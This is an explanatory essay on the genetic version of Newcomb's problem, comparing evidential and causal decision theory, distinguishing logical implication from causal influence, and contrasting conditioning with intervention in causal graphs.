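# Logical influence and logical implication: can choosing an action bear on a fixed fact about oneself?

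## What is the genetic version of Newcomb's problem?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. In most of its examples, the choice affects the outcome. Studying raises the chance of passing an exam, for instance, so a student who wants to pass has a reason to study. In a smaller group of puzzles, the choice is reliably correlated with some fact about the chooser's makeup that was settled long before, such as a gene, a brain state, a disposition or, for a computer program, its source code. Some philosophers hold that the chooser should act as if picking this makeup, since the choice implies it. Others reply that this treats the choice as if it caused something that came before it.

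Newcomb's problem is the best known of these puzzles. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor had already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The chooser knows all this. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which proposes a rival to the standard theories, adds that the predictor has already left for its next game, and that the chooser has watched it play a thousand times against similar people without an error.

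| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. An option that does better whatever the state of the world is called "dominant", and the dominance argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes is such an option. The predictor's record counts against the argument, since the people who took both boxes went home with $1,000, while those who took one went home with a million.

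The genetic version keeps the boxes and payoffs but changes how the predictor decides whether to put money in the opaque box. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a post by Caspar42 on the discussion forum LessWrong from January 2017 or earlier, supposes that a study has found a certain gene in most people who two-box in problems of this kind, but not in one-boxers. Omega, the forum's usual name for the predictor, looks only at the chooser's DNA and does not simulate the chooser. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the gene is absent and leaves the box empty if it is present. The chooser does not know whether they carry the gene. The table above still gives the payoffs, with "gene absent" and "gene present" as its column headings.

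Caspar42 suggested leaving Omega out of the causal diagram because it plays such a small role in this version of the problem. In the simplified diagram, a gene inclines its carrier to take both boxes and also causes one of them to be empty.

### The older cases

Nozick's 1969 paper already contained a medical example with this structure, which *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) retells with named characters. Joe knows that either Stu or Tom is his father. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to an inclination toward academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he notices that men in his position who go into athletics are less likely to be Stu's sons, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose a career on that basis, because nothing Joe does now can change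 who his father is.

The smoking lesion is the most discussed case of this type. In this hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, and smokers get lung cancer more often only because an inherited defect causes both the cancer and the taste for cigarettes. Schmidtz and Wright call this supposition the Fisher smoking hypothesis. A person who enjoys smoking and is certain that the hypothesis is true is better off smoking, whether or not they have the defect.

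Yudkowsky replaced cigarettes with chewing gum, on the ground that smoking really does cause cancer and that readers tend to let common sense override a stipulation. In his story, one study reports that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of everybody else. Then another study sorts people by a gene named CGTA:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
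| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

(The two sets of figures cannot describe exactly the same population, since no mixture of 89% and 8% gives 90%, but the pattern is clear.) Gum protects both carriers and non-carriers. Chewers die more often because carriers of CGTA are prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. If someone took up gum, a friend would have reason to worry, even though the gum itself is protective.

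In Caspar42's comparison, chewing gum corresponds to picking up the extra $1,000, CGTA to the two-boxing gene, and the abscess to the missing million.

| Case | Tempting act | Makeup that goes with it | What the makeup brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's career case | Becoming an academic | Being Stu's son | Inherited disease |
| Smoking lesion | Smoking | Inherited defect | Lung cancer |
| Chewing gum | Chewing | CGTA | Throat abscesses |
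| Genetic Newcomb problem | Taking both boxes | Two-boxing gene | Empty opaque box |

### The choice under EDT and CDT

Two theories dominate the discussion. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Both assign each act a weighted average of its possible payoffs, and they differ over the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the contrast as Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew it in 1978. Writing u(A, S) for the payoff of act A in state S, the two averages are:

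- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(A, S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(if A were performed, S would obtain) × u(A, S)

For the student, studying is both a sign of passing the exam and a cause of it, so it raises both probabilities. The two probabilities differ when an act is a sign of a state but does nothing to produce it. The CDT formula then uses the unconditional probability of the state, which is the same whatever the act.

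To apply EDT to the genetic problem one needs to know how good a sign each choice is. The post gives no figures, so let q be the share of one-boxers who lack the gene, and let the same q be the share of two-boxers who have it. Then:

- V(one box) = q × $1,000,000
- V(both boxes) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| q | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
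| 0.7 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The row for 0.9 matches the sums that Schmidtz and Wright work out for the original problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. They have to match, because the EDT formula is the same whether a predictor or a gene is behind the correlation. Setting the two values equal gives a break-even point of q = 0.5 + 1,000/2,000,000, or 0.5005. EDT therefore favours one box even when the gene matches people's choices only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

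The symmetry of q is a simplification. In general, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of lacking the gene is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. This threshold is the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. In the post's wording, one-boxers never have the gene, so the condition holds if more than one in a thousand two-boxers have it.

The direction of the percentages also matters. Schmidtz and Wright, crediting Isaac Levi, note that the chance of a prediction given a choice is not the same as the chance of the choice given the prediction. The same is true of genes. Suppose that 70% of carriers two-box and 70% of non-carriers one-box, but only one person in a hundred is a carrier. Then about 2% of two-boxers have the gene, and there is no q in the sense used above, because the two shares differ. EDT still favours one box, with an expected value of $995,690 against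 $977,974, but the margin is far narrower than 70% might suggest.

CDT needs none of this. Let p be the chooser's probability, before choosing, that they lack the gene. Taking one box has no effect on the gene and neither does taking both, so the same p goes into each sum:

- U(one box) = p × $1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more at every value of p. Raising the correlation to 100% changes nothing, since the correlation appears nowhere in the calculation. For the same reason CDT favours smoking, chewing gum and the academic career, while EDT, taken at face value, counsels against all three. (Some defenders of EDT deny this last step. They argue that a chooser who has noticed the craving already has the bad news, so that the act adds nothing to it.)

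### The pressure to name a difference

Philosophers are divided over the original problem. In the 2020 survey of the profession reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.8% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists were less evenly split, with 73% of 48 choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breakdown by field).

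These figures do not cover the genetic version or show how the same people would answer the medical cases. On LessWrong, the usual answers were to one-box and to smoke. Commenters on Caspar42's post treated it as close to a consensus that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right and that the smoking lesion refutes EDT. Nozick, who favoured two boxes, had already challenged one-boxers to explain why one should follow dominance in the inheritance cases but not in Newcomb's problem, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Even if they could not, Nozick thought, two-boxers would still have to explain why the inheritance cases seem so much clearer than Newcomb's problem.

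Part of the explanation may be that people do not quite believe the stipulations. Schmidtz and Wright say they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal bearing on the opaque box, but would have reason to take only that box if they could not rule the influence out. Even a follower of CDT could sensibly worry about this, because if there is a chance c that the choice controls the contents, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once c exceeds 0.001. Experiments with non-philosophers offer some support for this explanation. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier results: 483 of 652 *Scientific American* readers one-boxed in 1974, 17 of 19 participants did so in a 1979 experiment, and 65% of 40 did so in 1992, when the predictor was a computer program working from a database. The paper adds two new studies. A majority one-boxed in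 one study and two-boxed in the other, and the researchers think the second of these did more to exclude the idea that the choice affects the prediction. The studies were worded differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that some one-boxers are responding to a suspected influence. A DNA test leaves much less room for that suspicion than a mysterious superintelligence does.

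Yudkowsky's preliminary answer to Nozick is that people have a reason to resolve in advance to one-box, but no comparable reason to resolve not to chew gum. Someone who could bind themselves to one-boxing before the predictor made its forecast would cause it to fill the box, so even a follower of CDT would want to do it. Resolving not to chew gum wouldn't change whether someone has the CGTA gene. By this test, the genetic version of Newcomb's problem is like the gum problem, because the gene is fixed at conception, before anyone can resolve to one-box.

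Caspar42 instead attributed the difference to an assumption that the medical stories never state. Readers imagine that CGTA works through something like an itch, which a person who has read the study can notice and overrule. They do not imagine it influencing what anyone thinks about CDT and EDT. The two-boxing gene might influence those views, for example by making its carriers find the dominance argument convincing or interpret the study in a certain way. The chooser knows only that carriers end up taking both boxes. If this explains the difference, the genetic problem belongs with Newcomb's original, and Caspar42 presumed that most LessWrong readers would one-box in it.

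So two explanations that work equally well for one-boxing and smoking give opposite advice about the gene. The genetic version combines the money and reasoning of Newcomb's problem with the causal structure of the smoking lesion, so anyone who answers those two problems differently has to decide which feature explains the difference. People who follow either theory consistently avoid this difficulty. One commenter in the thread would take one box and not smoke, on the ground that the problems were never different. Another would smoke, and would take both boxes when the money depended on a gene, but would take one box in the original problem. This commenter argued that a decision can "logically influence" whether someone is a one-boxer but not whether they have a gene. Whether that phrase marks a real difference depends on whether choosing one box can bear on a gene that the chooser has carried,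 or lacked, since before birth, which the arithmetic does not settle.

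## What is the difference between implying a fact and influencing it?

In a comment thread below *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, already active in June 2015, one commenter said that a decision can "logically influence" whether someone one-boxes, but not whether they have a gene. A second commenter soon objected with a case where the correlation is 100%, so that everyone who takes one box has a one-boxing gene and everyone who takes both has a two-boxing gene. In that case, taking one box logically implies having the one-boxing gene. The second commenter asked what logical influence is, if it differs from logical implication.

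One reply was that a decision only reveals which genes a person has and cannot change them. The objector answered that this is also true of the original problem, where the choice reveals whether the million is in the box but cannot put it there.

None of them defined the phrase. Elsewhere in the thread, someone contrasted logical influence with causal influence, but then described ordinary evidence, like the evidence smoking gives about the lesion. Logical decision theorists have their own technical account, which is based on what a computation outputs. Part of the trouble is that the word "if" is ambiguous. The sentence "if I take one box, I lack the two-boxing gene" can be used to describe several different relations between a choice and a gene, and only some of them help a person decide what to do.

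### Four relations behind one "if"

The weakest form of implication is the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic. It is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a false first part is enough to make it true. "If Ann rings her sister tonight, she will win the lottery" is true in this sense on any evening when Ann doesn't ring. In the same way, "if he takes one box, it is full" and "if he takes one box, it is empty" are both true of a man who takes both boxes. Such conditionals can't guide a choice, because not taking the action is enough to make them true, and a program that searches for proofs about its own actions can go badly wrong by relying on them.

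One statement implies another, given some stated premises, when the first cannot be true while the second is false. Given the premise that a concert hall's staff let nobody in without a ticket, Ann's being in the hall implies that she has one. This must hold in every situation that fits the premise, not just on one particular evening. But the implication does not show what caused what. Ann has a ticket because she paid for one last month, and she could not have got one by walking into the hall.

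Evidence is a matter of probability. One fact is evidence for another when learning the first makes the second more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If A is evidence for B, then B is also evidence for A. A raises the probability of B exactly when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and swapping A and B doesn't change that inequality. Wet umbrellas in the lobby are evidence of rain, and rain is evidence of wet umbrellas, though one may be much stronger evidence than the other.

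The strongest evidence comes very close to implication. The same encyclopedia entry describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that tree rings carry the information that a tree is a certain age if, given the background conditions, the probability of that age is 1. A forester counting rings can then rely on them completely. But carving an extra ring into a tree would not make it older, because the carving would upset the background conditions that made the rings reliable.

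One thing causally influences another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Pressing a doorbell makes it ring, but playing a recording of the ring does not press the button. Causal models record this direction in their equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an equation such as H = F or G means that F and G determine H, not the other way round. In the genetic problem, the gene would appear on the right-hand side of the equations for the choice and for the contents of the opaque box, but the choice would not appear in the equation for the gene.

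| Relation | What it takes | Does it also run backwards? | In the genetic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | First part false, or second part true | Yes, with both parts negated | True of anyone who takes both boxes |
| Implication | Second part cannot fail while the first holds, given the premises | Yes, with both parts negated | Holds if no one-boxer can carry the gene |
| Evidence | One fact makes the other more likely | Yes, perhaps at a different strength | Holds at far weaker correlations too |
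| Causal influence | Changing one thing from outside would change the other | Not in general | Runs from the gene to the choice and to the money |

English grammar helps somewhat in telling these apart, as a well-known pair of sentences in the encyclopedia entry shows. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true as long as somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false if Oswald acted alone and no one was waiting to replace him. Similarly, a researcher who trusts a 100% correlation can say of any participant, "if she took one box, she lacks the gene". But the correlation alone does not support saying of a carrier who took both boxes, "if she had taken one box, she would have lacked the gene", because that would require her DNA to vary with her choice.

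### Reading the implication backwards

Any implication can be contraposed, which means negating both parts and swapping them. These two sentences are therefore equivalent:

- If I take one box, I lack the two-boxing gene.
- If I have the two-boxing gene, I do not take just one box.

(Here, lacking the two-boxing gene is equivalent to having the objector's one-boxing gene.) The upper sentence sounds like an opportunity and the lower one like a restriction on carriers, but they mean the same thing. The concert hall example works the same way. "If Ann is in the hall, she has a ticket" is equivalent to "if Ann has no ticket, she is not in the hall", and the staff make both true by turning away anyone without a ticket. A person without a ticket therefore cannot get one by going inside.

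Contraposition doesn't prove that the chooser lacks influence. "If I press the bell, it rings" contraposes to "if the bell does not ring, I have not pressed it", which also sounds like a restriction, yet pressing the bell does make it ring. In neither case does the implication show whether the chooser has influence. The wiring gives the person at the door power over the bell, and someone who claims a similar power over a gene has to point to something besides the implication.

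A two-boxer in the thread also objected to this idea, arguing that a person who does not know which of two worlds they are in cannot make world A more likely by reasoning "I am more likely to do X in world A, so I will do X". If they thought this worked, they would do X in either world, and doing X would no longer be a sign of world A. Someone replied that it would still be a sign, because the one-boxing gene is what makes a person reason this way. This reply is consistent if the correlation is 100%, but it preserves the correlation by assuming that carriers of the two-boxing gene never act on this reasoning, so anyone who does act on it already lacked that gene.

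The restriction is easier to see if the opaque box becomes transparent. Schmidtz and Wright say they would then take both boxes, since average payoffs stop mattering once the contents are visible. Suppose the correlation is still 100% and the chooser sees a million dollars in the box. The premises still imply that anyone who takes both boxes has the gene and finds the box empty. But this chooser can see that the box is full, so the premises also imply that they will take only one. If they took both anyway, the money would still be there, and the correlation would turn out to have been less than 100%.

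### From 100% to 99.9%

The implication can hold in one direction without a perfect correlation. In Caspar42's post, no one-boxer has the gene, so one-boxing implies that the gene is absent, although two-boxing is only evidence that it is present.

| | Gene absent | Gene present |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Never happens |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (happens in the post's version, never at 100%) | $1,000 |

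In another respect, implication needs more, because its premise must cover the chooser as well as the people in a study. Even if every one-boxer in a study's sample lacked the gene, the next one-boxer could still be a carrier. One commenter stipulated that the perfect correlation holds "in all possible circumstances". No set of results could establish this, so the implication depends on the stipulation.

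Now suppose that one in a thousand one-boxers carries the gene. Taking one box no longer implies lacking the gene, because it is possible to take one box and have it. Implication does not come in degrees. People do sometimes say "implies" when a choice only provides evidence. For example, Schmidtz and Wright, describing how one-boxers see the original problem, write that taking one box "implies a 90 percent chance of winning a million".

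Contraposition also fails when the implication is only highly probable. If 100 of 100,000 one-boxers carry the gene, and they are the only carriers, then 99.9% of one-boxers lack the gene, yet every carrier takes one box. If 100% of one-boxers lacked the gene, every carrier would have to take both boxes.

None of this changes the expected payoffs much. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the percentage applies to both groups, so that 99.9% of two-boxers have the gene.

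| Correlation | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | Advantage of both boxes under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Followers of EDT and CDT can each keep reasoning as before, but someone who takes one box only because the act implies a good fact no longer has a reason to do so.

Caspar42 pressed this point on a commenter who expected to be an exception to the correlation, asking whether they would assume they were in the 0.1% as soon as the figure dropped from 100% to 99.9%. The commenter had been thinking of a figure of around 70%. At 99.9%, they said, they would have to conclude that genes shape the details of people's thinking far more than the commenter had supposed, and that might be enough to make it a real Newcomb's problem. The commenter sensibly treats the percentage as a clue to how the gene works,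 without giving special weight to the gap between 99.9% and 100%. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Smoking Lesion*, likewise held that the lesion case and Newcomb's problem are equivalent whether both correlations are 100% or both are 90%.

There is some reason to treat certainty as special, because at 100% two of the four cells in the payoff table never occur, and the dominance argument compares each outcome that can occur with one that cannot. The commenter who expected to be an exception said that a perfect correlation makes the problem "very different". But a correlation of 99.9999% would restore all four cells, and no realistic study could tell it from 100%. It would be odd if the choice between a million dollars and a thousand depended on a difference that nobody could detect. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, argues that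 in the original problem it is irrational to care whether the predictor is infallible, and that the temptation to care comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

### The fact that this person one-boxes

The first commenter contrasted a gene with the fact that "this person one-boxes", and the two do differ. Taking one box makes it true that this person one-boxes, much as raising a hand makes it true that this person raises a hand. Nobody makes it true in this way that they lack a gene. If a bystander had promised $50 to anyone who one-boxed, the chooser could earn it by one-boxing, and followers of CDT and EDT would both count the money as a reason to one-box.

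This sort of influence is trivial, because controlling whether one one-boxes is just controlling one's own act. It doesn't extend to whether the box contains the million, which depends on the earlier forecast.

Perhaps the commenter meant a standing fact, that this is the kind of person who one-boxes, which the predictor could have examined. But that fact, like the gene, was there before the choice, and the two sides disagree about whether a choice can bear on such a fact. Logical decision theorists try to explain how it can by treating the act and the prediction as two results of a single computation, which does not produce the gene. Without some such account, the contrast shows only that one-boxing is something a person does and having a gene is not.

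### The missing premise

With a 100% correlation, the case for one-boxing on the strength of the implication looks like this:

1. If I take one box, I lack the gene.
2. If I lack the gene, the opaque box holds $1,000,000.
3. So if I take one box, I get $1,000,000.
4. By the same reasoning, if I take both boxes, I get $1,000.
5. So I should take one box.

A follower of CDT can accept lines 1 to 4 as statements about which things will be found together. None of them contains a "should", so line 5 needs the further premise that one should pick the act whose implied facts are best.

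This premise amounts to EDT in the special case of certainty. When an act implies a state, EDT gives that state a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0:

- V(one box) = 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000
- V(both boxes) = 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

The act with the best implied facts is then also the act with the highest EDT value. When the correlation falls to 99.9%, neither act implies anything about the gene, so the premise doesn't apply. The natural way to extend the premise is to weight the possible facts by how strongly each act indicates them, which is the same as using EDT.

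A follower of CDT would reject the premise, because one-boxing implies that the gene is absent but does not cause its absence. If they were somehow certain of taking one box, they would expect to find the million, but would still think that taking both would have gotten them $1,001,000.

So the dispute is not only verbal, because two people could stop using the phrase "logical influence", accept lines 1 to 4, and still choose differently. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, similarly describes Newcomb problems as an apparent clash between a principle of choice that is sensitive to causes and one sensitive only to evidence. Two-boxers prioritize their causal beliefs, and one-boxers prioritize their evidential beliefs.

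Some philosophers doubt that people can believe their choice is evidence of a fact without also believing that it causes the fact. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports Price's 1992 claim that anyone who believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on their choice must also believe they depend on it causally, whatever the story stipulates. If Price is right, even a follower of CDT should take one box, so causal and evidential reasoning no longer conflict. The blog essay *against newcomb* (2025) recommends that people who think they are in a genuine Newcomb problem revise their beliefs until they no longer think so. Both positions are harder to hold about the gene than about the mysterious predictor, because most people readily accept the idea of the smoking lesion. However, they are usually thinking of other people's smoking, and Price's claim is about how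 a person must see their own choice.

The premise about implied facts is appealing partly because it works so well in everyday life. Schmidtz and Wright say that we normally, and appropriately, treat a probabilistic connection as a sign of causal influence. They think the connection becomes irrelevant once we know that the influence is absent, and they illustrate this with John Calvin's teaching that the devout go to heaven. If people go to heaven because they are devout, we have every reason to be devout. But perhaps God has already settled who receives grace, and an urge to be devout is merely a side effect of having it. In that case, assuming that it is more fun to be a party animal, Schmidtz and Wright think the devout are giving something up for nothing. If we add that all devout people are saved and nobody else is, being devout implies salvation in both cases. Following the premise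 therefore leads to the same choice in both, even though Schmidtz and Wright regard the difference between them as decisive.

Its defenders have a better example, from a commenter under Caspar42's post, who imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies of one person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The second copy comes into existence a minute after the first and learns that the first has already decided. Schmidtz and Wright's version uses the payoffs of Newcomb's problem: a million dollars each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, who leaves the other player with nothing. If we stipulate that the copies always choose alike, the second copy's cooperation implies that the first cooperated, so a second copy who follows the premise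 will cooperate and leave with a million. One who follows CDT will defect, because the first has already decided.

Cooperating with a copy is harder to dismiss than devotion was in Calvin's case, because the copies reach their choices by the same reasoning. But the premise is only about what an act implies, so anyone who uses it to justify cooperating must also be devout if Calvin was right about grace, and must take one box when the money depends on a gene. Someone who wants to cooperate with the copy but take both boxes in the genetic problem needs a principle that distinguishes shared reasoning from a shared cause.

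## Does one-boxing on a gene reverse the direction of causation?

Perhaps the most common objection to one-boxing on a gene is that it gets cause and effect the wrong way round. A commenter under *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* accused such one-boxers of "reversing causal flow", because they try to determine their genetic makeup by deciding, when the makeup determines the decision. In steps, the objection is:

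1. The two-boxing gene causes its carriers to take both boxes.
2. Taking one box, or both, does not cause anyone to have or lack the gene.
3. Only the gene determines whether the opaque box is full.
4. Someone who takes one box in order to have the better gene treats the choice as if it fixed the gene.
5. By step 2 it does not, so one-boxing gains them nothing and costs them $1,000.

Someone in the thread replied that nothing is reversed, since people one-box because they have the better gene. This fairly describes how one-boxing comes about, but it doesn't answer the objection that the million gives no one a reason to one-box.

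Another commenter replaced the choice of boxes with a sneeze. Some people inherit a reflex that makes them sneeze in bright light. Omega checks whether a person has the gene for it, then makes them stare at a bright light. People with the gene get $1,000,000, and anyone who doesn't sneeze gets a separate $1,000. Anyone who can hold the sneeze in should do so, and if it takes effort, they can be pleased, because that suggests they have the gene. The example is persuasive partly because a sneeze doesn't result from reasoning. A forced sneeze would be poor evidence of the reflex, whereas the two-boxing gene might work through the reasoning that leads to the choice.

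### Revealing the million and changing it

In the exchange about logical influence, one objection was that a choice only reveals the gene. The LessWrong user Unknowns replied that the choice only reveals the contents of the box in the original Newcomb's problem too, and regarded the two problems as identical. The distinction between revealing and changing is not a reason to one-box in the original problem and two-box in the gene version.

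Critics of one-boxing on the gene needed causation to work differently in the original Newcomb's problem to justify treating the two problems differently. One critic claimed that causality in the original "genuinely flowed in the reverse", since the predictor either sees the future or runs a simulation, which amounts to playing time forward and then going back. Unknowns called this absurd, because causes only run from past to future. The critic replied that hypothetical cases need not follow the laws of reality.

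Someone else pointed out that Nozick describes a predictor with a very good record but no backward causation. The critic conceded that the simulation could take place entirely in the predictor's head, and made a weaker claim instead, that the predictor in the original problem is, for all practical purposes, "taking your decision into account", while the gene test uses a known procedure that does not. The critic would therefore two-box on the gene, and would one-box in the original problem if the chance of a wrong prediction was below 0.1%.

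(The 0.1% is a mistake. On the EDT sums, one-boxing stays ahead until the chance of error reaches 49.95%.)

### What Nozick stipulated

Nozick's 1969 paper mentions influence backwards in time only in a footnote. He thought it might be the only basis for refusing to follow dominance in some choices, but he did not pursue the idea. He also said that if the predictor did look into the future and see the choice being made, "there is no problem", and one should take only the opaque box (quoted in Craig 1987, *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*). So the critic's first claim turns Newcomb's problem into an easier one, in which the choice causes the prediction and even CDT recommends taking one box.

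Craig reports the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that one-boxing would make sense if a causal line ran back from the choice to the prediction and then forward to the money. Craig, who identifies the predictor with God, denies that foreknowledge requires backward causation. He argues that a statement about what someone will do tomorrow is true because of what they do tomorrow, and that God knows every true statement. On his account, the link between the choice and the statement is semantic, not causal. Even if Craig is right, his argument does not apply to the gene, because DNA is not a statement or belief that a later choice could make true.

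Nozick also thought the crucial fact was whether the actions "influence or affect which state obtains", not when the box is filled. He imagined the predictor making its forecast, the player choosing, and the money going into the box only afterwards, based on the forecast. The box would still be unfilled when the player chose, but the player would have no more influence over its contents than in the original problem. In the gene version, if a clinic had the chooser's DNA on file and filled the box next week, the case for taking both boxes would be just as strong.

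The critic's weaker claim also conflicts with the paper, because Nozick stipulated that the player's actual decision is no part of the explanation of the prediction. When someone in the thread raised this, the critic answered that the predictor takes into account its *prediction* of the decision. This answer has some merit, because Nozick observed that we can't explain why the box is full without mentioning the player's action, since we have to say what the predictor believed the player would do. But Omega needs no such belief if it uses a DNA test, and could fill the same boxes for the same people even if the gene affected only their eye colour.

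But a prediction can be about an event without the event influencing it. A forecast of rain is about tomorrow's rain, and tomorrow's rain has no effect on today's forecast. Nozick added that the player's initial state helps to explain both the action and the contents of the box. That is the same common-cause structure as in the genetic problem. (He admitted that one may still be unable to shake off the feeling of influencing the past, a feeling that Michael Dummett's case of acting for the sake of a past event also exploits.)

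### The same objection to the original problem

Unknowns described the original Newcomb's problem as one where Omega looks at a disposition the player had from the beginning, and puts in the million if it is a disposition to one-box. The disposition later causes the player to take one box, and the player cannot change that disposition because it is in the past. If we replace "gene" with "disposition" in the five steps above, the objection is as strong as before.

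A brain scan is an intermediate case. The web essay *Newcomb's Problem* suggests that a neurophysiologist could predict a person's choice from a sophisticated scan. Nobody would say that the choice had changed the earlier scan. Yet the scan, like a DNA test, examines a physical state from which the choice later comes.

The reversal objection therefore counts against one-boxing in both problems or in neither. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a follow-up post from January 2017, defends one-boxing in the medical cases as well. People who one-box in the original problem but two-box on the gene need another difference between the two. *notes on can you control the past* may provide one. It holds that a decision procedure can exist at several points in time and control what comes after each of them, but nothing before its earliest instance. A predictor's simulation might count as an instance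 of the procedure, while a gene fixed at conception presumably comes before all of them. But this proposal relies on a broader idea of control than the causal arrows represent, so the reversal objection alone cannot support it.

Unknowns also imagined a computer program making the reversal objection in the original problem. The program reasons that it cannot change how it was written, that acting like a one-boxer will not give it a one-boxer's code, and that it may as well take both boxes. Omega has read the code, foreseen this reasoning, and left the box empty. Unknowns took this to show that the reasoning is bad. A two-boxer can reply that the program was right about its situation, since the box was already empty when it chose. One critic objected that a program's code is its reasoning rather than a cause of it, unlike a flag in the code that is merely correlated with one-boxing.

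### What if everyone reasoned this way?

Invented figures help test the earlier objection that reasoning from the choice to the gene would destroy the correlation, and the reply that only people with the right gene would reason that way.

Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 carry the two-boxing gene. Before anyone hears the argument, 450 of the carriers would take both boxes, and 450 of the non-carriers would take only one. The argument then spreads through the group, and the same share of would-be two-boxers switch to one-boxing among carriers as among non-carriers.

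| Would-be two-boxers converted | Number who one-box | One-boxers lacking the gene | Number who two-box | Two-boxers lacking the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 90% | 500 | 10% |
| Half | 750 | 63% | 250 | 10% |
| Nine in ten | 950 | 52% | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 0 | No such people |

The correlation weakens as the argument persuades more two-boxers to take one box, but it disappears only if all of them are persuaded. Even if nine in ten are, EDT values taking one box at about $521,000 and taking both at $101,000.

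The converts are worse off than the table suggests. They come from the 500 would-be two-boxers, of whom only 10% lack the gene, whether or not they were converted. So for someone who knows they would have two-boxed before hearing the argument, taking one box is no evidence that they lack the gene. Their expected payoff is $100,000 with one box and $101,000 with both. A commenter asked whether a chooser should look at all one-boxers or only at those who one-box grudgingly because of EDT.

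Caspar42 answered that the correlation should hold for grudging one-boxers too, and suggested that the people in the original study might themselves have heard about an earlier study. This requires the gene to affect who finds the argument convincing. If the argument convinced only non-carriers, for example, every convert would lack the gene, and so would 500 of the 550 one-boxers. The reply that only the right people reason this way therefore depends on how the gene works, and would fail if the gene only made people want to take the extra $1,000.

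In the original problem, people converted by the argument do better if they hear it before the forecast, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about resolving in advance. In the genetic problem, 500 boxes stay empty however many people the argument converts. This difference is a reason to spread the argument early in the original problem, but it is less clear what reason it gives someone who first hears of the boxes after the forecast.

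### Inferring backwards without causing backwards

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others. The graph for the genetic problem needs four variables: the gene, the choice, the contents of the opaque box, and the payout. Arrows run from the gene to the choice and the contents, and from the choice and the contents to the payout. No arrow runs from the choice to the gene or the contents.

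For the first three variables, the graph lets us write the probability of any combination as a product:

P(gene, choice, contents) = P(gene) × P(choice given gene) × P(contents given gene)

Suppose we learn that someone from the group of 1,000, before any conversions, took one box. *Conditioning* on that fact means leaving the graph as it is and ignoring everyone who took both boxes. Of the 500 people who remain, 450 lack the gene, so the probability that this person lacks it rises from 50% to 90%. An effect can be evidence of its cause, so we can infer from the choice back to the gene, against the direction of the arrow, and then from the gene forward to the money.

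*Intervening* on the choice is different. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes it as cutting a variable off from all its usual causes and forcing it to take a particular value. In the graph, the arrow from the gene to the choice disappears. In the formula, the middle factor goes:

P(gene, contents, if one box is forced) = P(gene) × P(contents given gene)

If an experimenter made all 1,000 people take one box, 500 of them would still lack the gene, so being forced to one-box is not evidence about a person's DNA.

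| | Gene absent, if one box | Gene absent, if both boxes | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the choice | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Intervening on the choice | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

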